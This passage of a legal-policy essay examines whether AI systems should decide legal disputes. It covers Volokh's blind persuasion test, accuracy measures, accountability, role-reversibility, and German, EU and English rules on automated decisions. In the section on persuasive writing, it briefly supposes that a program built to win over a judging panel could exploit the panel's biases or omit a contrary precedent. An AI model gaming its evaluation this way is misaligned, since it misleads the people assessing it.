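Ebrahimi Afrouzi rejects the premise that people should judge the output and ignore the method. He imagines a "syntax monster" that studies patterns in earlier texts and can predict, word for word, what a judge would write. It orders Tom to pay Chris ten shillings, and Tom asks why. The true explanation, that certain words tend to follow certain others, may account for where the order came from, but it is not a justification for the order.

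Ebrahimi Afrouzi argues that systems built on data have the same defect, however accurate they become, because they reach their results through correlations. His standard for human judges is low. A clerk who refuses a claim only because a rule requires it has a legal reason for the decision, even if the rule is bad. A program with hand-coded rules might also meet this standard, since he limits his argument to systems that rely on correlations.

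Volokh anticipates this kind of objection with two imaginary AI judges. Judge Hal's programmers gave it the rules of law and instructions for reconciling them. Judge Robby generates millions of opinions and compares each with the binding precedents. If a panel finds Robby's opinions more faithful to the law than Hal's, Volokh sees no reason to prefer Hal. He also says human judges often don't know why they reached a decision. He therefore asks an AI judge only for reasons that support its result, even if those reasons didn't produce it.

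Ebrahimi Afrouzi sees this as a concession, because anyone can write a justification after the fact, even for a decision made by tossing a coin. He accepts that human judges may sometimes deceive themselves, but thinks they can at least decide for legal reasons. If they could not, that would be an objection to human judges too, not a defence of AI ones. He finds juries harder to explain, because they give no reasons for their verdicts.

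Part of this dispute is about what it means to decide for a reason. In the war crimes experiment, GPT-4o changed its decision when researchers changed the precedent, so the precedent affected the result. Ebrahimi Afrouzi could answer that the model follows precedents only because judges usually do, and that predicting what judges do is different from accepting a precedent as a reason. But if both processes always produced the same decisions, one could fairly ask what a claimant would lose by having the model decide.

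His best answer is that in many cases no outcome is right until an acceptable process produces it. Even a perfectly accurate opinion poll could not replace an election, because the winner's claim to office depends on people having voted. If legal decisions are like that, a perfect prediction of what a judge would decide is still not a judgment. This argument applies best to open conflicts, because when a clear rule settles a case, the claimant can check the result against the rule and the process matters less.

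### Whether persuasive writing shows sound reasoning

*Generative Misinterpretation*, by Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein, challenges the use of persuasion as evidence. It responds to lawyers and judges who have used language models to interpret legal texts. One of these lawyers, Adam Unikowsky, gave Claude the files of entire cases and asked it to write the judgments.

They argue that such methods must overcome two problems. The first is that the results may be unreliable. If a small change to the prompt reverses the answer, the result means as little as a survey that asks one person improvised questions. The second is that the method may not measure the right thing. A huge, well-designed survey of breakfast cereal buyers could establish exactly how hot they think the surface of the sun is, but not how hot it is.

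A well-argued opinion used to be decent evidence that somebody had worked through the law, because it was hard to write one otherwise. Grimmelmann and colleagues say that language models break this connection, since they can produce convincing legal prose for a conclusion without checking it. They argue that courts exercise power over people and that this power is legitimate only if the process behind it meets certain standards of rationality. They take no position on whether computers could have moral faculties.

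Volokh's test can address much of the reliability problem. The organisers could reword the facts, reverse the order of the arguments and run every case many times. A program that kept changing its answers would fail. Volokh also expects retired judges to resist manipulation because they have listened to skilled advocates for decades.

The other problem is harder to fix. A program built to persuade a panel may learn to exploit the panel's weaknesses as well as meet its standards. Judges in the war crimes experiment favoured a sympathetic defendant without saying so. If retired judges have the same tendency, a program could win by favouring sympathetic parties and writing only about precedent. An opinion based on Case 1 could also persuade by omitting Case 2, if the panel read nothing else. To prevent this, the organisers would have to give the panel the full file and the best opinion for the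 other side, and the panel would then be doing much of a judge's work itself.

### What accuracy would mean

Hasday is open to AI judges but thinks Volokh was wrong to choose persuasiveness as the standard. He uses H.L.A. Hart's example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. Suppose you are sure that the rule does not cover a father with a baby stroller. A clever opinion against the father persuades you that the case is close, though you still think he should win. A one-line opinion in his favour does not change your view. The first opinion was more persuasive, but you think it is wrong.

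Volokh counts an opinion as persuasive only if the reader agrees with its result, so the example does not quite refute him. But the reader might have been fully persuaded and still have been mistaken. Hasday also doubts that people would agree on who the experts are.

He prefers to measure accuracy, and begins by separating determinate cases from indeterminate ones. A case is determinate if all judges would agree on it after reviewing everything. A sceptic might assume that a program gets every indeterminate case wrong. It would still be more accurate than human judges overall if

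A × (C − D) > B

Here A and B are the numbers of determinate and indeterminate cases in every hundred, and C and D are the shares of determinate cases that human judges and the program get wrong. If 95 cases are determinate, and human judges get 8% of them wrong while the program gets none wrong, the program avoids 7.6 mistakes. That is more than the five indeterminate cases, so even the sceptic should accept that the program is more accurate.

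Hasday thinks that automated umpires in baseball meet this condition, because they have to call every pitch and most pitches are clear. Courts rarely meet it, because lawyers tend to bring them uncertain cases. If 40 cases in a hundred were indeterminate, a perfect record on the other 60 would avoid only about five human mistakes. A benefits agency is more like the umpire, since it has to decide every claim. Its ordinary claims could therefore show that a program is accurate on such claims, but not that it would decide the late benefit claim well, because that claim is indeterminate.

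For courts, Hasday suggests comparing how often higher courts agree with a program's decisions and with those of human judges at the same level. The higher courts would review a random sample of decisions, and the comparison would exclude cases in which they overruled a precedent that the lower court had to follow. This test replaces the disputed panel of experts with judges whose authority the legal system already recognises. But until a higher court has chosen between Case 1 and Case 2, the test measures only how well the program predicts that choice.

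He also considers a program that predicts how each human judge on a court would vote and follows the majority. He justifies this with the Condorcet jury theorem, which states that if judges decide independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a majority is more likely to be right than any one of them. For example, if three judges are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right about 65% of the time.

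Even finding the majority can require a choice. In Hasday's example, two judges each have a two-thirds chance of granting a request, and a third is certain to refuse. If the program counts each judge's more likely vote, the request succeeds by two to one. If it instead predicts what a randomly assigned judge would do, the request fails, because the chance of refusal is five in nine. The theorem also assumes that there is a right answer for the majority to find.

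For people who want human judges to decide doubtful cases, Hasday sketches a compromise based on a system used in minor league baseball. A human judge would decide first, and the loser could appeal to the program. If the program agreed with the judge, the loser would pay a penalty, such as the other side's legal fees. This would discourage parties from appealing anything but clear mistakes. In a benefits system, the penalty would have to be small, or poor claimants could not risk an appeal.

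### When the law may not contain an answer

Whether a decision in an open conflict can be accurate depends on an old disagreement in legal philosophy. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart argued that legal rules have clear applications and doubtful ones. A ban on vehicles in a park covers cars, but the rule alone may not determine whether it covers roller skates. Precedents leave similar gaps. Hart thought that when existing law does not determine the answer, the judge has discretion and makes new law on that point. She should still have good reasons, such as the purpose of the rule and the interests at stake, but another judge could lawfully decide the other way.

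Ronald Dworkin argued in "Hard Cases" (1975) and *Law's Empire* (1986) that there is almost always a right answer, even if lawyers disagree about it and nobody can prove it. He thought the law contains principles as well as rules, and he imagined an ideal judge called Hercules, who looks for the principles that best fit and justify the legal system as a whole. In the late benefit claim, Hercules might treat Case 2 as a mistake if he found that courts rarely let public bodies profit from their own misleading statements, or Case 1 if he found that the law consistently protects deadlines.

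Dworkin objected that, on Hart's view, a person can lose a case because of a rule the judge invented after the event. Hart answered in a postscript published in 1994 that the law in such cases was unsettled, so the loser had no clear law to rely on.

Volokh hoped to avoid this dispute by measuring persuasion, but the dispute affects what his test can show. If Dworkin is right, one program can be better than another at finding the answer to the late benefit claim, and a panel's agreement is fallible evidence that a program has found it. If Hart is right, the claim has no single correct answer to find. The panel can still reject opinions that misstate the law or rely on bad reasons, but several acceptable opinions may remain.

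### Two persuasive opinions on the late benefit claim

Suppose both judgments come from the English Court of Appeal, which may choose between its own conflicting decisions. Program A follows Case 1 and finds for the claimant, because an agency should bear the consequences of its misleading letter. Program B follows Case 2 and finds for the agency, because officials cannot properly check a claim after so long. Ten retired judges read both opinions blind, and five agree with each. The programs agree on every other test case, and both do better than the average judge.

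Volokh's formula does not settle the claim. Neither result's opinion is more persuasive than the other's, so both results satisfy the condition. A programmer would have to add a tie-break, perhaps a random choice or the first result on the list, and the tie-break would decide the case.

Suppose the panel prefers Program A's opinion by six to four. This is very weak evidence of anything, because ten judges tossing coins would split at least that unevenly about three-quarters of the time. A panel of a thousand that split 600 to 400 would show a real preference. For Dworkin, that could be some evidence that the claimant should win, as long as the judges are better than chance at such questions. For Hart, it would show what most of the judges would choose if the choice were theirs.

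Even a clear preference may depend on who is on the panel or how well each program writes. If Program B's developer improved its prose and 150 judges changed sides, the agency would win, even though the law on late claims and the facts of this claim had not changed.

The preference also matters less if the panel never considered late claims. The programs differ only on these claims, and a panel can read only a small sample of cases. If the sample included no late claims, both programs would pass with identical records, and the court's choice of supplier would determine how late claims are decided. If the sample did include one, the panel made the choice, and the program merely applies it to later claimants.

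Volokh could reply that two equally good human judges might also disagree about the claim, and that the result would then depend on which of them heard it. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks human judges earn the right to choose by being better at it. But when two equally good judges disagree, skill cannot explain why the decision of the one who hears the case binds the parties. It binds them because her office gives her the power to decide. A program that won the competition would be a strong candidate for such an office, but somebody would still have to appoint it. Volokh accepts that a program would need the authority to decide, and says that putting one on the US federal bench should require a constitutional amendment.

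## Whether the choice must belong to a person who answers for it

A judge's office gives her the power to decide cases and makes her accountable for her decisions in ways that a stranger with the same legal skill would not be. She has to explain each decision, another court may overturn it, and in an extreme case she can lose her post. Several arguments against AI judges start from this accountability. They would apply even to a program that had won Volokh's blind competition, because they concern who makes the decisions, regardless of how good those decisions are.

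### The parts of accountability

Accountability has four parts:

- **Authorisation:** a law gives the decision-maker the power to decide this kind of case.
- **Reasons:** the decision-maker has to state grounds for the decision, and other people can hold her to them.
- **Review:** somebody else can examine the decision and change it.
- **Consequences:** a decision-maker who decides badly can lose something, such as a promotion, a reputation or the office itself.

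A statute authorises an official, through her agency, to refuse the late benefit claim. If she does, she must write down that she followed Case 2 and why. A tribunal can reverse her decision, and her manager can discipline her if she ignored the evidence. Not every human decision-maker fits this pattern as closely.

| | Authorisation | Reasons | Review | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits official | Statute, through the agency | Written | Tribunal | Discipline or dismissal |
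| Appeal judge | Appointment | Published | A higher court, if there is one | Removal, very rarely |
| Jury | Law, for one trial | None | Limited | Almost none |
| Language model deciding alone | None, unless a law grants it | Written, but another run may give different ones | Possible | None for the model |

Accuracy is separate from authority, since a retired judge may have the better answer to the late claim but cannot bind anyone. Explaining how a model came to prefer Case 2 is not enough either because, as with the syntax monster, the explanation does not justify the refusal.

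Legal liability, the duty to compensate people for harm, is also different. Vos (2026), in *John Lehane Memorial Lecture*, describes a statement on liability for AI under English law from a taskforce he chairs. The taskforce considers that a business is likely to be liable if its chatbot harms consumers by giving them false information. Having to pay such compensation does not give a developer the right to decide claims. English judges have that right without the liability, since a losing party can usually appeal against their decisions but cannot sue them for damages.

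### Making law without the power to make it

The argument from authorisation has four premises:

1. In an open conflict, existing law does not require either result.
2. Whoever settles the conflict therefore adds a rule to the law or to an agency's policy, at least if the same answer will apply to later cases.
3. Only bodies that a constitution or statute empowers may add such rules.
4. No law has given this power to a language model or to the company that trained it.

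If all four are true, neither the model nor the company may settle the late benefit claim.

In The New Indian Express, Saai Sudharsan Sathiyamoorthy, an advocate at the Madras High Court, defends something close to the second premise. He says that using AI in court is more like legislating than deciding, because training has fixed the answer before the dispute arises. He compares it to a self-driving car whose makers decided years earlier whom it would hit in an emergency. Lawyers already have a rule against this, the rule against fettering discretion. A public body with discretion may adopt a policy, but it must remain willing to hear each applicant and to depart from the policy when the facts require it.

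His description fits a hand-coded program exactly. It fits language models less well, since many of the models in Suttle and Lillis's trials changed sides depending on who argued the case. But Katz and Zamir found that models told to follow the law largely ignored justice in the individual case. An official who exercised a discretionary power that way would probably be acting unlawfully.

Dworkin would reject the first premise, since he thinks judges find the answer rather than invent it. His view gives only limited support to letting a machine choose. The judges in Case 1 and Case 2 presumably also believed they had found the right answer, so the legal system still needs a rule about whose answer counts.

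A legislature could, however, expressly authorise an AI system to make the choice. Vos accepts this for the English courts, where he says the right to a human judicial decision is deeply entrenched and only legislation could change it. Sometimes an ordinary statute would not be enough. Australia's constitution requires a jury for trials on indictment under federal law, and Vos finds it hard to imagine that a machine could count as one. The argument therefore allows AI decision-makers, provided that somebody with the necessary power has first authorised them.

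How much that agreement achieves depends on the statute's terms. Suppose a statute lets the benefits department use a computer program to decide late claims, but doesn't settle whether Case 1 or Case 2 prevails. The supplier may end up choosing. If a later update reverses that choice, the law on late claims will in practice have changed without a vote or a judgment. Parliament could avoid this by giving misled claimants a fixed two-year period, which removes the conflict. It could also require the department to decide which judgment the program follows, and to publish that decision before the program handles any claims.

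Buying an AI system for the courts can shift power from judges to administrators even if no statute changes. In *Intelligence v Independence*, Rozenberg reports a lecture in which Dame Victoria Sharp, then one of the most senior judges in England and Wales, warned that if efficiency is the main aim in designing, buying and evaluating court AI, managerial objectives may come to override the judiciary's constitutional function. An administrator who picked the fastest model could influence how judges resolve conflicts between authorities without having been given that power.

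### Who stands behind the reasons

When legal authorities conflict, the losing side also had a good legal argument. According to the answerability argument, the decision-maker owes that side a reason, and giving one means committing to defend it when challenged, apply it to the next claimant, and admit the mistake if it turns out to be bad. A language model can write out a reason, but it isn't bound to give the same one tomorrow and faces no consequences if the reason was poor. The decision therefore has to be made by a person or body that can take on these commitments.

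Australian Public Law's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada that tests this argument. An AI tool would read the transcripts and evidence from hearings about unemployment benefits and recommend a ruling, to cut the work from three hours to five minutes. A human referee would sign the ruling, or revise it if she disagreed. She would not have written the reasons, but judges also sign opinions that their clerks drafted. Her signature makes the reasons hers as long as she has considered them and would defend them, but it is hard to consider them properly in five minutes.

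Defenders of AI judges can answer that human judges face few consequences either. US federal judges serve for life, and Congress has only ever removed eight of them. This protection is deliberate, because a judge who fears dismissal may hesitate to rule against the government. If accountability depended on the threat of dismissal, making judges more independent would make them less entitled to decide. Judges answer for their decisions mainly by giving reasons and submitting to appeals. A court can also hear an appeal against a model's decision, which makes the contrast between judges and software less sharp.

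An agency can also answer for its software, as the UK government did when it defended the Universal Credit regulations in court, lost, and changed them. An agency that used a language model could announce that its system follows Case 2, defend that policy before a tribunal, and drop it if it lost.

This works only if the agency has its own reason for following Case 2. If it can say only that the model followed Case 2, it has accepted responsibility for a decision it cannot justify. If it has a reason, the agency has made the choice and the model merely applies it, which satisfies the answerability argument. An institution can therefore choose once for thousands of claims and answer for that choice, without a person deciding each claim.

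Individual claimants would still need a way to object. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, observe that American proposals for regulating AI concentrate on rules set in advance and oversight of whole systems. They argue for adding an individual right, modelled on due process, to contest AI decisions. In the late benefit claim, such a right would do little for the claimant if the official hearing the challenge had no power to prefer Case 1.

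### Judges who live under the law they apply

Another objection is based on the idea that judges and the people they judge should be equals. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, argue that in a democracy the people who judge should themselves be open to judgment. Their main example is the criminal jury. A juror who convicts a thief could one day be a defendant, which encourages her to see the defendant as someone she might have been. It also makes the verdict a form of self-rule, because citizens both judge and are subject to judgment. An AI judge cannot go to prison or lose a benefit, so it can never change places with the person it judges. They conclude that the legal system will not be ready for AI judges until it also has AI defendants.

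Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, say that some judgments should stay human even if machines become demonstrably better by every measure of results. They add that role reversal helps judges show mercy, that a humane legal system needs mercy, and that mercy could not be automated even in principle.

Lord Sumption, a retired justice of the UK Supreme Court, similarly thinks that judging involves moral and emotional responses as well as analysis. In a June 2026 newspaper article, summarised in Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*, he wrote that AI cannot empathise with people and their failings.

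A model can produce lenient decisions. Katz and Zamir's models set the legal rules aside when told to do justice. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez could reply that leniency on instruction is not mercy, because mercy has to come from someone who could have been in the defendant's position. But in the war crimes experiment, human mercy went to the sympathetic defendant, and an unlikeable one may reasonably object to that.

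Human judges cannot always change places with the people before them either. A US citizen who hears deportation cases cannot be deported, and a well-paid judge is unlikely to need the means-tested benefits she rules on. Many existing courts therefore fail if role reversal requires a real chance of changing places. They pass if it requires only that judges are subject to the law in general, but then it is less clear why a judge should feel that she could have been the person in front of her.

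Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, criticises the argument, although he also criticised Volokh's case for AI judges. He argues that role reversal is valuable because it serves other ends, and that AI judges might achieve those ends without it. For example, role reversal discourages human judges from making harsh rules that will never apply to them. A model has no property, relatives or career to protect, so it may not need that discouragement. But the company that trained it has interests, and might be a party to a case the model decides.

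Self-rule is a better reason than mercy for leaving open conflicts to people. Choosing between Case 1 and Case 2 sets a rule for everyone the agency misleads, whereas mercy relaxes a rule for one person. People who might receive a misleading letter, and whose taxes fund the benefit, have some reason to choose a rule they could accept whether as the person misled or as a taxpayer.

### Frozen law and shifting values

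Suppose judges have decided 100 late claims and followed Case 1 in 70 of them. An agency trains a program on these decisions, and the program follows Case 1 in all of the next 900 claims. The agency then trains a new version on all 1,000 decisions, 97% of which follow Case 1, although no judge has reconsidered the question since the first 100.

Systems that learn from past decisions tend to repeat them, but courts sometimes need to depart from the past, so handing decisions to such systems may stop the law from developing. Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, named this type of risk "technological-legal lock-in" in 2019. Inner Temple's *Artificial Intelligence and Professional Ethics* argues that an AI system may contain the words of famous judicial innovators such as Lord Denning, but does not yet have their vision of what the law could become.

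Models can sometimes favour change. In Coan and Surden's simulation, a short instruction made both models overrule the abortion precedents. The timing of legal change would then depend on whoever writes the instruction.

Developers can also revise their models. If a higher court overrules Case 2, an agency can update its program overnight, while officials may keep applying the old rule for months out of habit. The agency in the example could have trained the new version on the judges' decisions alone. Human courts can freeze the law too, as the House of Lords did until 1966.

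But revision helps only if somebody can tell that the law has gone wrong. Hilborne's *Sales* (2026) reports that Lord Sales, the deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, warned in a November 2026 speech that judges' critical faculties will atrophy if machines do their research, analysis and writing. He suggested that some lawyers may have to train without AI so that they can supervise it. According to Legal Cheek's *AI risks de-skilling the next generation of lawyers, warns Supreme Court justice* (2026), he thought the greater long-term danger was that people will gradually lose the ability to tell when a machine is wrong.

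Re and Solow-Niederman worry more about what people will want from the law than about its content. They distinguish equitable justice, which relies on discretionary moral judgment, from codified justice, which favours standard treatment. AI judges would be efficient and would at least look impartial, so people who got used to them might come to value codified justice more, which would make AI judges more attractive. Re and Solow-Niederman expect the greatest effect in areas where people now value discretion most, such as criminal justice and appeals.

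Retraining a model would not reverse such a change, because the public's own values would have shifted. The change might be an improvement, since a claimant who loses when someone with an identical claim won has good reason to want standard treatment. But nobody would have chosen the change, and later opinion polls would be poor evidence that it was good, because respondents would be applying the values the system had encouraged.

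### Huq's challenge to a right to a human decision

If these arguments succeed, it may seem natural to give everyone a legal right to a human decision. *The right to human decision* lists the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union and the United States among the governments that have endorsed some version of this right.

Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, tested four possible justifications and found that none of them supports the right in general:

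- Human decisions might be more accurate across the population.
- The people affected have an interest in taking part and in giving and receiving reasons.
- A machine's decision might be badly reasoned or might not treat the person as an individual.
- Machine decisions might harm people other than those they are about.

Huq thinks the limits on machine decisions should depend on what prediction technology can do. Within those limits, he would usually replace the right to a human decision with a court-enforceable right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". In statistics, predictions are well calibrated if outcomes occur about as often as predicted, so that outcomes given a 70% chance occur about 70% of the time.

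Two of his examples show why the issue is hard. A woman in Arkansas was refused housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her, and the error was corrected only because one conscientious person looked into it. But in Flint, Michigan, officials gave in to community pressure in 2018 and stopped using a program that was very good at finding dangerous water pipes, and the people who took over found far fewer of them.

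The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* similarly concludes from Huq's article that people should insist on better decisions, whether humans or machines make them. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, object to automating decisions just because humans make mistakes. They argue that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations, which a comparison of error rates leaves out.

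Huq's challenge is strong for the decisions he has in mind. He limits it to high-volume decisions with enough past data for good predictions, such as welfare and bail, and says this excludes many matters that courts now decide at trial. Most late claims would fall within those limits, but the claim that Case 1 and Case 2 leave open does not fit them well. An engineer can dig up a pipe to check whether a program was right about it, but no later event will show whether the claimant should have won. One could therefore calibrate the program only against what officials and judges tend to decide, so a right to a well-calibrated decision would be a right to an accurate forecast of their choice.

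Huq also observes that people choose the data and design the software, so humans take part in every machine decision and the dispute is about when they do so. This observation fits the answerability argument better than his conclusion suggests. A person can choose between the two judgments after reading the claimant's file, or an agency can choose for all claimants before the program runs. Either arrangement can be accountable. In a third arrangement, a developer influences the result through training without having thought about late claims, and nobody can give the claimant a reason for the result.

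### What agreement between the parties can settle

Consent can give an AI system authorisation it would otherwise lack. Two businesses that disagree about an invoice may settle it by negotiating or tossing a coin, so it is hard to see why they should not choose an AI arbitrator to decide it in place of a court. Vos sees no apparent objection in principle when the parties are commercially competent. He notes that people already accept machine decisions on eBay, which by his account handles 60 million disputes a year and resolves 90% of them without human intervention. Lord Sales pointed out in his November speech that European human rights law already lets people waive parts of the right to a fair trial, if they do so voluntarily and are properly informed.

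The parties can consent only for themselves. An arbitrator's award normally binds nobody else, but a court's precedent binds people who took no part in the case. Suppose the late claimant and the agency let a model decide in a court whose judgments bind lower courts, and the model follows Case 2. The next person the agency misleads will lose because of an agreement she did not make. A legislature could prevent this by declaring that AI judgments create no precedent, but then the conflict between Case 1 and Case 2 would remain unresolved no matter how many claims the model decided.

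Consent also works better when the parties do not know which side they will be on. Businesses can agree on an AI arbitrator when they sign a contract, before either knows who will break it, but a benefits claimant already knows her side. If the agency tells her that its model follows Case 2, she will refuse to use it, and if the agency does not tell her, her consent is not informed.

Vos insists that consent must be free as well as informed. He predicts that many people will prefer a decision within minutes, at little or no cost, to waiting months or years for a judge. Someone with no income can hardly choose freely between the two. Her consent would mean more if she could get a human hearing soon enough to support herself until then.

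### What senior judges have said

British judges who spoke publicly in 2026 mostly welcomed AI as an assistant but differed about whether it should ever decide cases. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New Position Statement On Judicial Use Of AI* (2026) describes the official position in England and Wales as being that AI supports judicial decisions and does not replace them. Baroness Carr, the Lady Chief Justice, told a parliamentary committee, "We are not talking about AIs doing the judging", according to Legal Cheek's *AI is helping litigants in person draft better submissions* (2026).

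Lord Reed, the president of the UK Supreme Court, treats the issue as one of public trust. Legal Cheek's *Supreme Court president raises alarm over AI deciding legal cases* (2026) reports his view that difficult legal questions do not suit a "computerised binary response". He gave the example of the 87 pages his court needed to decide what "woman" means in a statute. A language model could also write 87 pages, so length and nuance alone no longer distinguish a judge's answer from a machine's. His worry about trust is harder to dismiss, and Lord Sumption shares it. Sumption predicts that people will accept an adverse decision less readily from a machine than from a person. Vos expects litigants to gain confidence once machines prove at least as reliable as judges. Neither prediction, even if correct, would show whether the public's trust was deserved.

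Vos was Master of the Rolls, the head of civil justice in England and Wales, when he gave his lecture in Sydney in August 2026. In a lecture published by the Judiciary of England and Wales, *Lawyers and Legal Education in the Machine Age*, he called it inevitable that machines would at least inform or direct routine judicial decisions. In Sydney he repeated that AI will become the judge in some fields and places, but argued that the rule of law requires courts to resist this unless the parties consent. He thinks an AI can probably never be the "independent and impartial tribunal" that the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees, though he acknowledged that some disagree. He finds it hardest to say where a machine stops assisting a judge and starts deciding.

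Vos also described the views of his host, Andrew Bell, the Chief Justice of New South Wales, who calls his own approach "relatively conservative". According to Vos, Bell's concerns include poor training data, hidden bias, invented material, and confident answers that the system withdraws when challenged. These are mainly doubts about reliability, and better models may resolve them. Other problems Bell raised, such as users' ignorance of how a system works, would make it hard for a person to answer for a decision even if the system were reliable.

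Lord Sales was the most open to experiments, although he offered them as possibilities, not recommendations. He mentioned low-value civil disputes and, separately from cases where the parties consent, suggested that AI might make the first decision in fields such as planning and welfare, with a human court able to review it. He relied on European case law that allows specialist officials to decide first if a court supervises them properly. He said serious criminal cases are a very different matter. On this model, AI could make the first decision in a person's case without their agreement, which Vos's principle would forbid if that decision counted as judicial.

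The late benefit claim is a welfare case, so it could fall under Lord Sales's model. How well the model would work depends on the reviewing court's powers. If the court can decide afresh which judgment to follow, a judge makes the choice and answers for it. If it can only check whether the law allows the program's decision, it may have to let either answer stand. If the claimant does not appeal, the court can do nothing, and the program's choice of Case 2 would be final even if nobody at the agency had ever compared the two judgments.

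## What courts and legislatures allow

Lord Sales's model would probably need a statute that lets a program decide first. Several legal systems already have rules about when software may decide and when a person must. They use different criteria: whether the law leaves the official any discretion, what role the software plays, how the decision affects the person concerned, what procedure applies when cases conflict, or whether the parties agreed. Only the Chinese rules deal directly with conflicting judgments. For the others, one has to infer who would choose between Case 1 and Case 2, and sometimes no particular person would.

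### Decisions that leave no discretion

German law has the most precise test. Since 2017, section 35a of the federal Administrative Procedure Act has let an agency issue an administrative act (a formal decision in an individual case) without human involvement. Under the text in Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, a legal provision must permit the automation, and the decision must involve neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. A margin of assessment is an authority's latitude to apply a vague legal term with only limited court review, as when it marks a state exam.

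Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer (2026), in *Germany*, a survey of automated decisions by German authorities, explain that section 35a does not authorise any automation by itself. A more specific law must authorise it for each type of decision. The legislature wanted to confine automation to situations that computers handle easily and courts can review in full. A typical example is the rule on broadcasting fees, Gesetze Bayern's *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden*, which allows public broadcasters to send fee notices automatically only if no discretion or margin of assessment exists, as section 35a also requires.

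This test can let a program decide a case despite an open conflict between authorities, because German law does not treat such a conflict as discretion. Section 32 of the same Act, for example, requires an agency to excuse a missed statutory deadline if the person was not at fault. After a year, the person can no longer ask for this unless force majeure, an event beyond their control, prevented them from asking sooner. Suppose one judgment held that a misleading official letter counts as force majeure and another held that it does not. The agency would still have no discretion, because the Act requires it to excuse the delay if the conditions are met, and a court can fully review whether they are. Section 35a would therefore let a program refuse a late claim if another law permitted automation, although someone would first have to tell it which judgment to follow.

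The test bars machines from making choices that the legislature deliberately gave to officials, but not from making those that exist only because two courts disagreed.

Social benefits fall under a separate code with a looser test. Guckelberger (2024) explains in *Algorithmenbasierte Verwaltungsentscheidungen*, a lecture on algorithmic decisions, that section 31a of the tenth book of the Social Code permits full automation as long as there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case. The same test applies to tax assessments. Within that limit, the agency decides whether to automate. An agency that knew that Case 1 and Case 2 conflict could treat this as a reason to pass the claim to an official, and arguably should. If nobody at the agency had noticed the conflict, the program would continue to process the claim automatically.

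Another German rule gives the claimant some protection. Agencies that use automatic devices must consider relevant facts that the person concerned provides and that the automatic process would have missed. The Landtag of Baden-Württemberg copied this duty from federal law in a bill to amend the state's administrative procedure act. If the online form had no box for "the agency misled me", the agency would still have to read the claimant's explanation. But the duty covers only facts, so it would not require anyone to look for a second judgment.

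She also might not learn which judgment the agency followed. Since 1976, German law has allowed agencies to skip the hearing, and in some circumstances the written reasons, when they issue decisions with the help of automatic devices. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer report that scholars want courts to read these exceptions narrowly, because written reasons are one of the few ways to find out how an automated decision was made.

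If the conflict reached the Federal Social Court, human judges would settle it. A division that wants to depart from another division's ruling must refer the question to the Grand Senate, a larger panel of the court's judges.

Fully automated decisions remain rare in German practice. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer find that software which only advises officials is far more common and faces few legal barriers, even where the official has discretion. They warn that officials may stop using that discretion and accept whatever the software recommends.

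### Systems that help judges

The European Union's AI Act classifies AI systems by their use. Its list of high-risk uses includes AI that helps a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, and apply the law to a concrete set of facts. The same entry covers similar uses in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration. Another entry covers AI that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits. A language model that handled the late benefit claim would therefore be high-risk whether the agency or a court used it.

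High-risk systems are legal, but the provider must design them so that the people overseeing a system can understand its limits, stay alert to their own tendency to over-rely on it, and disregard or reverse its output. A person adversely affected by a decision can also ask the agency to explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision.

Under recital 61 of the EU AI Act, AI may support a judge's decision-making power but not replace it, and the final decision must remain "a human-driven activity". Recitals explain the purpose of an EU law and help courts interpret it, but they do not create duties on their own. No article of the Act expressly requires a judge to make the final decision, though national constitutions and procedural laws usually do.

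The Act's definition of AI excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. A hand-coded program that refused every claim more than a year late would therefore fall outside the Act, regardless of how it treated Case 1. The Act also exempts a system on the high-risk list if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only prepares material for a later human assessment. The recitals give indexing and searching files as examples. A supplier of a tool that finds and sorts judgments might claim this exemption, although the high-risk list's entry on courts specifically mentions researching the law. If such a tool returned only Case 2, it would settle the claim before the human assessment began.

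None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The duties for AI in courts and benefits now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as machinery on 2 August 2028.

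England and Wales rely on the judges' own policy. In October 2026 the senior judiciary published a position statement from Sir Colin Birss, its lead judge for AI. Legal Cheek's *Judiciary gives AI cautious thumbs-up (but draws line at robot judges)* (2026) reports that, under the statement's central test, an AI tool may not decide the result of a case or "displace judicial reasoning, analysis or discretion". A responsible judge must also review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work, and remains fully accountable.

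This goes further than requiring a human signature. If Case 1 and Case 2 came before an English judge, she could not sign off on a model's ranking of them, because ranking them is legal analysis. She would have to choose between them herself, or in the Court of Appeal, the panel would.

The duty to verify is harder to apply to a search than to a summary. A judge can open Case 2 and check that the model summarised it correctly. To check that the model left nothing out, she would have to repeat the search herself, which removes most of the benefit of using the tool. A central steering group is the only body that oversees the development, piloting and deployment of AI tools for judges. It would be the natural body to examine how those tools find and rank authorities, since an individual judge is badly placed to investigate this.

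In 2023 Birss used ChatGPT to write part of a judgment and took full personal responsibility for the text. He explained that he already knew the answer and could recognise an acceptable version of it. This check works well for a summary of settled law, but a judge facing an unresolved conflict has no known answer to compare with the draft.

More detailed guidance, the Judiciary of England and Wales' *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), accompanies the statement and stresses that judges are personally responsible for everything produced in their name. The guidance also applies to clerks, judicial assistants and legal advisers, who often do the research. Neither document governs officials at a benefits agency, where the late claim would start.

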